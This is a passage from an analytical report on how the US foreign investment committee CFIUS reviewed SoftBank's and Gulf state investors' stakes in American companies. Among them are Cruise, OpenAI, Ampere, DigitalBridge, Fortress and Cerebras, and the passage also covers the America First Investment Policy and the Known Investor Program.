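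Cruise told Reuters in July 2019 that CFIUS had approved the investment, 13 months after GM announced it. The approval allowed SoftBank to take a seat on Cruise's board. *US clears SoftBank's $2.25bn investment in GM-backed Cruise* (2019), the Reuters story as published by Arab News, cites an unnamed source who said the committee relied on new assurances that SoftBank would have no access to Cruise's technology. Two people close to the deal said approval had not always seemed certain.

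Under these terms, SoftBank gained a voice on the board but, if the source was right, no access to the technology. Either right can make a small stake reviewable. The parties had anticipated some of these issues a year earlier, since their June 2018 agreement had separate clauses on technical information, competitively sensitive information and the screening of directors.

According to Reuters' sources, CFIUS was concerned that SoftBank had invested in many transport companies, some of them in China, and encouraged its portfolio companies to share information. The committee feared that technology could pass from Cruise to the Chinese companies, and was especially concerned about SoftBank's investment in Didi and its co-investments with Tencent. The sources did not mention Saudi Arabia or Abu Dhabi. The concern about China would have existed even if SoftBank had supplied all of the Vision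 Fund's money itself.

David Turetsky, a former official at the telecoms regulator, told Bloomberg in 2018 that CFIUS would focus on SoftBank's ties to Chinese entities when it reviewed the merger of Sprint and T-Mobile. Bloomberg's list of those ties included Foxconn, a Vision Fund investor that has most of its factories in China.

SoftBank never made the second payment, of $1.35 billion. GM invested that amount itself in March 2022, when it bought the Vision Fund's stake for $2.1 billion (GM, 2022). Cruise had met the condition for SoftBank's payment a month earlier by starting fully driverless operations, according to *GM shuts the door on a Cruise IPO* (Hetzner, 2022). Hetzner linked the purchase to GM's efforts to bind Cruise more closely to itself after the departure of Cruise's chief executive, who was thought to want a stock market listing. He did not suggest that CFIUS played a part.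 Cruise became a wholly owned subsidiary in February 2025 (GM, 2025).

### Concessions, lobbying and influence

In his April 2019 interview with Reuters, Claure defended the concessions SoftBank had made to get CFIUS to clear its deals. The company had agreed to give up board seats and access to sensitive information, and to take a more passive role in some startups. He said SoftBank would not have accepted such terms if its business were running companies, but "We are in the business of investing." He declined to say which companies the concessions covered, so it is hard to judge how much SoftBank gave up.

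Claure had also expanded SoftBank's presence in Washington after becoming chief operating officer in May 2018. SoftBank hired Ziad Ojakli, a former Ford lobbyist, to improve its relations with regulators. It added a former White House staffer and a Commerce Department deputy that autumn, and in January 2019 it made Jeffrey Dressler, a former adviser to members of Congress, its national security policy director. Claure said the task was to explain to the government what SoftBank was. In March 2019 SoftBank announced a $5 billion fund for Latin America, where CFIUS would have little authority, though Claure insisted that the company was not retreating from the United States.

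One objection to Claure's defence is that a large shareholder can influence a company without sitting on its board. The Saudi Gazette version of the interview notes that SoftBank sometimes made companies meet performance goals before paying them, and generally barred founders and employees from selling their shares. At Uber, SoftBank's purchase had triggered changes that took away the extra votes of early backers, including co-founder Travis Kalanick. When the deal closed, Misra was already urging Uber to focus on the Americas, Europe and Australia rather than Asia, where SoftBank had also invested in Didi and other ride-hailing companies. Claure himself said SoftBank had all the access it wanted to Uber's executives.

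Bloomberg considered the seats more important and reported that SoftBank would lose its ability to influence Uber's direction without them. Access to executives gives an investor less influence than a vote on the board. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had said privately that he wanted more independent directors who weren't major shareholders, so SoftBank could not count on getting a seat after the listing.

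How much SoftBank's remaining influence mattered for national security depends on what CFIUS was worried about. If CFIUS feared that SoftBank would steer an American company's strategy, giving up board seats was only a partial remedy. At Cruise, the reported fear was that technology would reach Chinese companies. Barring SoftBank from seeing the technology was a more direct remedy for that than having it give up a board seat, provided that someone enforced the ban.

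## Gulf capital and SoftBank's AI deals since 2023

In most of the 2018 and 2019 deals, SoftBank managed the fund and Gulf states supplied most of its money, so it was hard to tell which of them CFIUS was worried about. Since then they have largely invested separately. SoftBank financed its next fund itself and bought American AI and infrastructure companies, while state investors from Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia bought stakes in American companies directly. The later deals therefore allow a rough comparison of how CFIUS treats each investor on its own.

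### Who paid for Vision Fund 2

SoftBank started Vision Fund 2 in 2019, but Misra (2021) noted in *ANNUAL REPORT 2021 SoftBank Vision Funds* that the fund "has yet to have an external close", meaning that no outside investor had formally committed money. The report left open the possibility that outside investors would join later.

The fund was still small in March 2021, with $6.7 billion invested. *Investor Briefing SoftBank Vision Funds* (Govil, 2026) reports that by March 2026 it had spent $97.7 billion and had commitments of $139.2 billion, well above the first fund's $98.6 billion. Govil's table describes these as commitments from limited partners, a term that can include SoftBank's own money, as it did in the first fund, so it is unclear from the total whether anyone else had joined. The 2021 statement is good evidence that Gulf states did not finance the fund's early purchases, but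 weaker evidence about its later ones. SoftBank has disclosed where much of the money came from for the largest of those, OpenAI.

### OpenAI

In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI and planned for co-investors to provide $10 billion of that (SoftBank Group, *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2025). It paid $7.5 billion in April and $22.5 billion on 26 December, both through Vision Fund 2, and co-investors put in $11 billion. SoftBank then owned about 11% of OpenAI (SoftBank Group, *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, 2025).

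Two months later SoftBank promised another $30 billion, again through Vision Fund 2, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). This was part of a larger round, in which Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia were the other main investors. OpenAI secured $122 billion in commitments at a valuation of $852 billion, according to a Taiwanese news report, Newtalk新聞's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026). SoftBank paid in three instalments of $10 billion, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026. In its November results, SoftBank reported a total investment of $64.6 billion and a stake of about 13%, according to a Chinese business news site, 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

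The extra $30 billion raised SoftBank's stake by only about two percentage points because OpenAI was also issuing shares to other investors. If the $852 billion valuation included the new money, the round would have diluted SoftBank's existing 11% to about 9.4%, and the $30 billion would have added 3.5%, for a total of roughly 13%.

SoftBank borrowed the money for the 2026 instalments of its OpenAI investment. SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (First Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) and *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026) disclosed that it drew $10 billion from a short-term bank facility for the April payment and another $10 billion for July's. It funded the October payment with bonds it had sold in September, and had repaid the bank loans by November. Some of the lenders or bondholders may be from the Gulf, but lenders don't ordinarily get the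 kind of say over a fund's purchases that PIF had in the first Vision Fund.

The co-investors of 2025 are harder to assess because SoftBank's completion announcement did not name them. They supplied more than a quarter of the $41 billion raised under that commitment. If a Gulf state fund was among them, its treatment under CFIUS rules would depend on the rights it received and on whether it held OpenAI shares directly or through a vehicle SoftBank managed.

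The same announcement did not mention CFIUS, a board seat or access to OpenAI's technology. A 13% stake with a single board seat would not necessarily give SoftBank control, but the seat would make the investment reviewable if OpenAI is a TID US business. OpenAI could well qualify, as it has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Govil, and may hold sensitive personal data about many of them. Without that seat or another of the qualifying rights, the stake would be reviewable only if it gave SoftBank control.

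### Ampere and DigitalBridge

SoftBank made two other large American purchases directly rather than through the Vision Funds. Both gave it full ownership, so CFIUS had jurisdiction under the old control test and no limited partner's rights were at issue.

The first was Ampere, a Californian company that designs processors for cloud computing and AI. SoftBank announced the $6.5 billion purchase on 20 March 2025. The deal needed approval from CFIUS and the antitrust authorities, according to SoftBank's lawyers, Morrison Foerster (2025). It closed on 25 November, within the period the lawyers had expected. SoftBank Group's *Completion of Acquisition of Ampere Computing Holdings LLC* (2025) did not mention CFIUS or any conditions. The deal's completion implies that CFIUS cleared it, but the parties may have accepted unpublished conditions.

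This outcome is notable because chip design is a sensitive business, and a sole owner can normally expect access to its company's technology. At Cruise, by contrast, SoftBank reportedly had to forgo access to the technology because of its ties to Didi and other Chinese companies. It still had some of these ties when it bought Ampere. Govil lists Didi among the holdings that caused losses at the first Vision Fund in early 2026. The Didi holding may have mattered less for Ampere, however, because Ampere designs server processors, whereas Cruise was in the same line of business as Didi.

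SoftBank agreed on 29 December 2025 to buy DigitalBridge for about $4 billion, including debt. DigitalBridge, a Florida asset manager, managed $108 billion of data centres, mobile phone towers and fibre networks. SoftBank Group (2025) described the purchase as a way to secure capacity for AI. *SoftBank/DigitalBridge* (2026), from the specialist news service The Capitol Forum, cited unnamed sources who said the parties had filed with CFIUS by late January. It suggested that the deal could be an early test of the Treasury's new fast track for allied investors.

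The closing date does not show whether CFIUS handled the case faster than usual. Baldock (2026), in *SoftBank completes $3.1bn purchase of DigitalBridge*, reported that the deal closed on 1 October, about eight months after the reported filing. The companies had always expected to close in the second half of 2026, and other regulators' approvals may have determined the timing.

DigitalBridge remains separately managed under its existing chief executive, Marc Ganzi. The arrangement resembles the limits that CFIUS reportedly put on SoftBank's control of Fortress in 2017, but the parties announced it when they signed the deal, before the reported filing. They may have designed it to reassure CFIUS, or to keep Ganzi and the firm's clients.

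The extent of SoftBank's control could also affect the limited partners whose money DigitalBridge invests. If SoftBank controls the general partners of DigitalBridge's funds, foreign investors in those funds can no longer rely on the 2018 reform's limited-partner test for new American purchases. PIF was in the same position at the first Vision Fund.

### Fortress passes from SoftBank to Abu Dhabi

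Fortress is the closest to a direct comparison because CFIUS reviewed its purchase twice, by Japan's SoftBank in 2017 and by Mubadala, an Emirati state investor, several years later. In May 2023 SoftBank agreed to sell its 90% stake to Mubadala and Fortress's managers at a valuation of $3 billion for the whole company, slightly less than SoftBank had paid.

In 2019 CFIUS cleared Mubadala, then a limited partner in the Vision Fund, to buy 10% of Fortress. Raising that stake to about 70% required another review. In July 2023 the Financial Times reported that the committee was examining the United Arab Emirates' ties to China. Walter-Warner repeated that report in *SoftBank’s $3B Fortress sale under scrutiny* and added that the Biden administration was worried by signs that China was building a military facility in the UAE.

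CFIUS approved the purchase in 2024 after Mubadala made concessions. Fortress's data and technology would stay in the United States, and its managers would run it day to day, according to the business news outlet EnterpriseAM. Mubadala leads a group that owns 68% of the equity, but the managers, with 32%, appoint most of the board. The companies said Fortress would keep "full autonomy over investment processes and decision making, personnel and operations".

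SoftBank had reportedly given up day-to-day control of Fortress too, so that condition was not unique to an Emirati owner. It may reflect what CFIUS wants from any foreign owner of a large American asset manager. If the managers' majority on the board means that Mubadala does not control Fortress, Fortress also has a stronger case for being treated as American when its own funds buy companies.

The published accounts of the 2017 and 2023 reviews differ on the data and technology rule and on the reason for concern. In 2017, Bloomberg's sources mentioned the breadth of SoftBank's and Fortress's combined holdings. In 2023, the reported concern was the buyer's home country, specifically its relations with China. This is the clearest account in any of these cases of a Gulf investor's nationality mattering to CFIUS, but it depends on unnamed sources. SoftBank may also have accepted a similar data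 rule in 2017 that nobody reported.

### Rain AI and Cerebras

Gulf investors also had trouble with much smaller stakes in AI chip companies. In November 2023 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that the Biden administration had forced Prosperity7, a venture capital fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian startup. Prosperity7 had helped lead a $25 million investment in Rain the year before. SoftBank was not involved in the deal. A forced sale is a harsher outcome than any publicly known in SoftBank's cases. CFIUS gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether the problem was Saudi ownership itself, Saudi Arabia's links to China or the rights that came with the shares.

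Cerebras, another Californian designer of AI chips, was able to keep its Gulf investor, G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that was also its largest customer. In its September 2024 prospectus for a planned stock market listing, Cerebras disclosed that the two companies had notified CFIUS of G42's agreement to buy shares and then changed the terms so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. Cerebras announced at the end of March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared the investment.

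Like the Vision Fund in 2018, G42 used non-voting shares, but for a different purpose. The Vision Fund reportedly bought non-voting shares that it could later convert into voting shares, whereas G42 gave up voting rights after a filing had already been submitted. Non-voting shares do not remove every source of influence, because a company has good reason to listen to its largest customer even if that customer cannot vote.

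G42 had also sold its stakes in Chinese businesses, including about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's owner, and was prepared to stop using Huawei equipment. EnterpriseAM described these steps as an effort to satisfy American partners and linked them to Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024.

### The America First Investment Policy

The White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), President Trump's memorandum of 21 February 2025, made distance from China an explicit test for foreign investors. Restrictions on investing in companies in critical technology, infrastructure, personal data and other sensitive fields are to ease in proportion to an investor's "verifiable distance and independence" from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and other adversaries. The others are Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the government of Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela.

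The memorandum welcomes money from allies and partners, some of which it says have "tremendous sovereign wealth funds". State ownership is therefore not an objection in principle, which helps PIF and Mubadala. Investors may have to avoid partnerships with adversaries in return for faster reviews. That condition could be awkward for SoftBank, which has a history of investing alongside Tencent, and for Gulf states that do business with both the United States and China.

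Passive investors from any country are welcome if they get no votes, board rights, managerial influence or access to nonpublic technology. G42's non-voting shares in Cerebras broadly meet these conditions, based on the published terms. A fund that bought non-voting shares with a right to convert them later would have a weaker claim to being passive.

The memorandum also calls for mitigation agreements to consist mainly of concrete tasks with an end date, instead of permanent and expensive obligations. SoftBank's 2013 agreement over Sprint included both a task that Sprint could finish, removing Clearwire's Huawei equipment, and a continuing duty to get government approval of suppliers. The terms reported for Fortress, on data and day-to-day management, look like continuing duties too. If CFIUS follows the new policy closely, it may have to address such concerns in other ways, or accept that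 some cases need long-term conditions.

The administration wants to give CFIUS stronger powers over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign investor builds something new instead of buying an existing business. CFIUS has had little authority over these. SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed AI investor, are both partners in Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI, and could face more scrutiny there if Congress agreed. Abu Dhabi had earlier invested with SoftBank as a limited partner in the Vision Fund, which SoftBank manages.

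The memorandum did not itself amend the law or give investors any enforceable right. It also did not extend the existing exemption for allied investors to Japan or the Gulf states.

### The Known Investor Program

The Treasury announced the promised fast track in May 2025 as the Known Investor Program. Foreign investors that often file with CFIUS would answer a long questionnaire in advance, so that the committee would already know about their ownership and management when it reviewed a deal. The Treasury has been testing this with a small group of frequent filers from different countries and keeps their names confidential. In September 2026 it was still preparing the full programme and expected to introduce it in 2027, according to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

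Draft conditions appeared in the Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Among other things:

- The investor must have submitted at least three deals to CFIUS in the past three years and expect to submit another within 12 months.
- No adversary government may own more than 10% of the investor or have the right to appoint a director.
- None of its directors or officers may be a national of an adversary country or mainly based in one.
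- To its knowledge, it must not use equipment from companies on certain US government blacklists.

Ampere and DigitalBridge would give SoftBank two of the three filings. SoftBank's 2019 board would have made it ineligible because one director, Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma, was a Chinese national. The equipment rule could also exclude any SoftBank telecoms business that still used Huawei products, since Huawei is on one of the blacklists. But an investor chooses which of its entities to include in its application, so SoftBank could leave such a subsidiary out.

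The draft conditions are mostly about who owns and runs the investor and whose equipment it uses. None of them excludes an investor for holding shares in a Chinese company, so SoftBank's stake in Didi would not disqualify SoftBank, nor would G42's former stake in ByteDance have disqualified G42. G42's use of Huawei equipment would have disqualified it. An investor could meet all the conditions and still have the kind of Chinese connections that have delayed past deals, although the Treasury says it will examine independence from adversaries as a central part of the programme.

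Government ownership or a Gulf headquarters doesn't disqualify an investor, so Mubadala and PIF could qualify if they file often enough. Emirati investors seem well placed as a group because the United Arab Emirates, like Japan, was among the five countries whose investors filed most often in 2024, according to *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

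The programme's benefit may be modest. CFIUS states on its website that the programme does not change the committee's jurisdiction or legal procedure, and that taking part does not guarantee approval. CSIS points out that early disclosure helps only with the part of a review that concerns the buyer. CFIUS would still have to examine how sensitive each American target is, and an investor it already knows well might save little time. Some investors told the Treasury that the extra paperwork could deter them, and asked for lower filing costs or a presumption that their future deals carry less risk.

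Most deals get through without a fast track. According to the Treasury, CFIUS approved about 70% of deals in the first phase of review over the past five years, and more than 90% overall. Delays are concentrated in harder cases. Parties withdrew and refiled roughly a quarter of deals in 2024, often because they needed more time to negotiate conditions, and CSIS reports that some advisers tell companies to allow five or six months. A Japanese or Gulf investor's purchase of an AI chip company is likely to be one of the harder cases, even if CFIUS already knows the buyer.

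The Treasury's proposed questionnaire would also require funds to name everyone with an interest of more than 5% in a participating entity and the members of any limited partner advisory committee, and to describe the powers that foreign governments hold. The manager of a fund like the first Vision Fund would have to explain a veto like PIF's before finding a company to buy.
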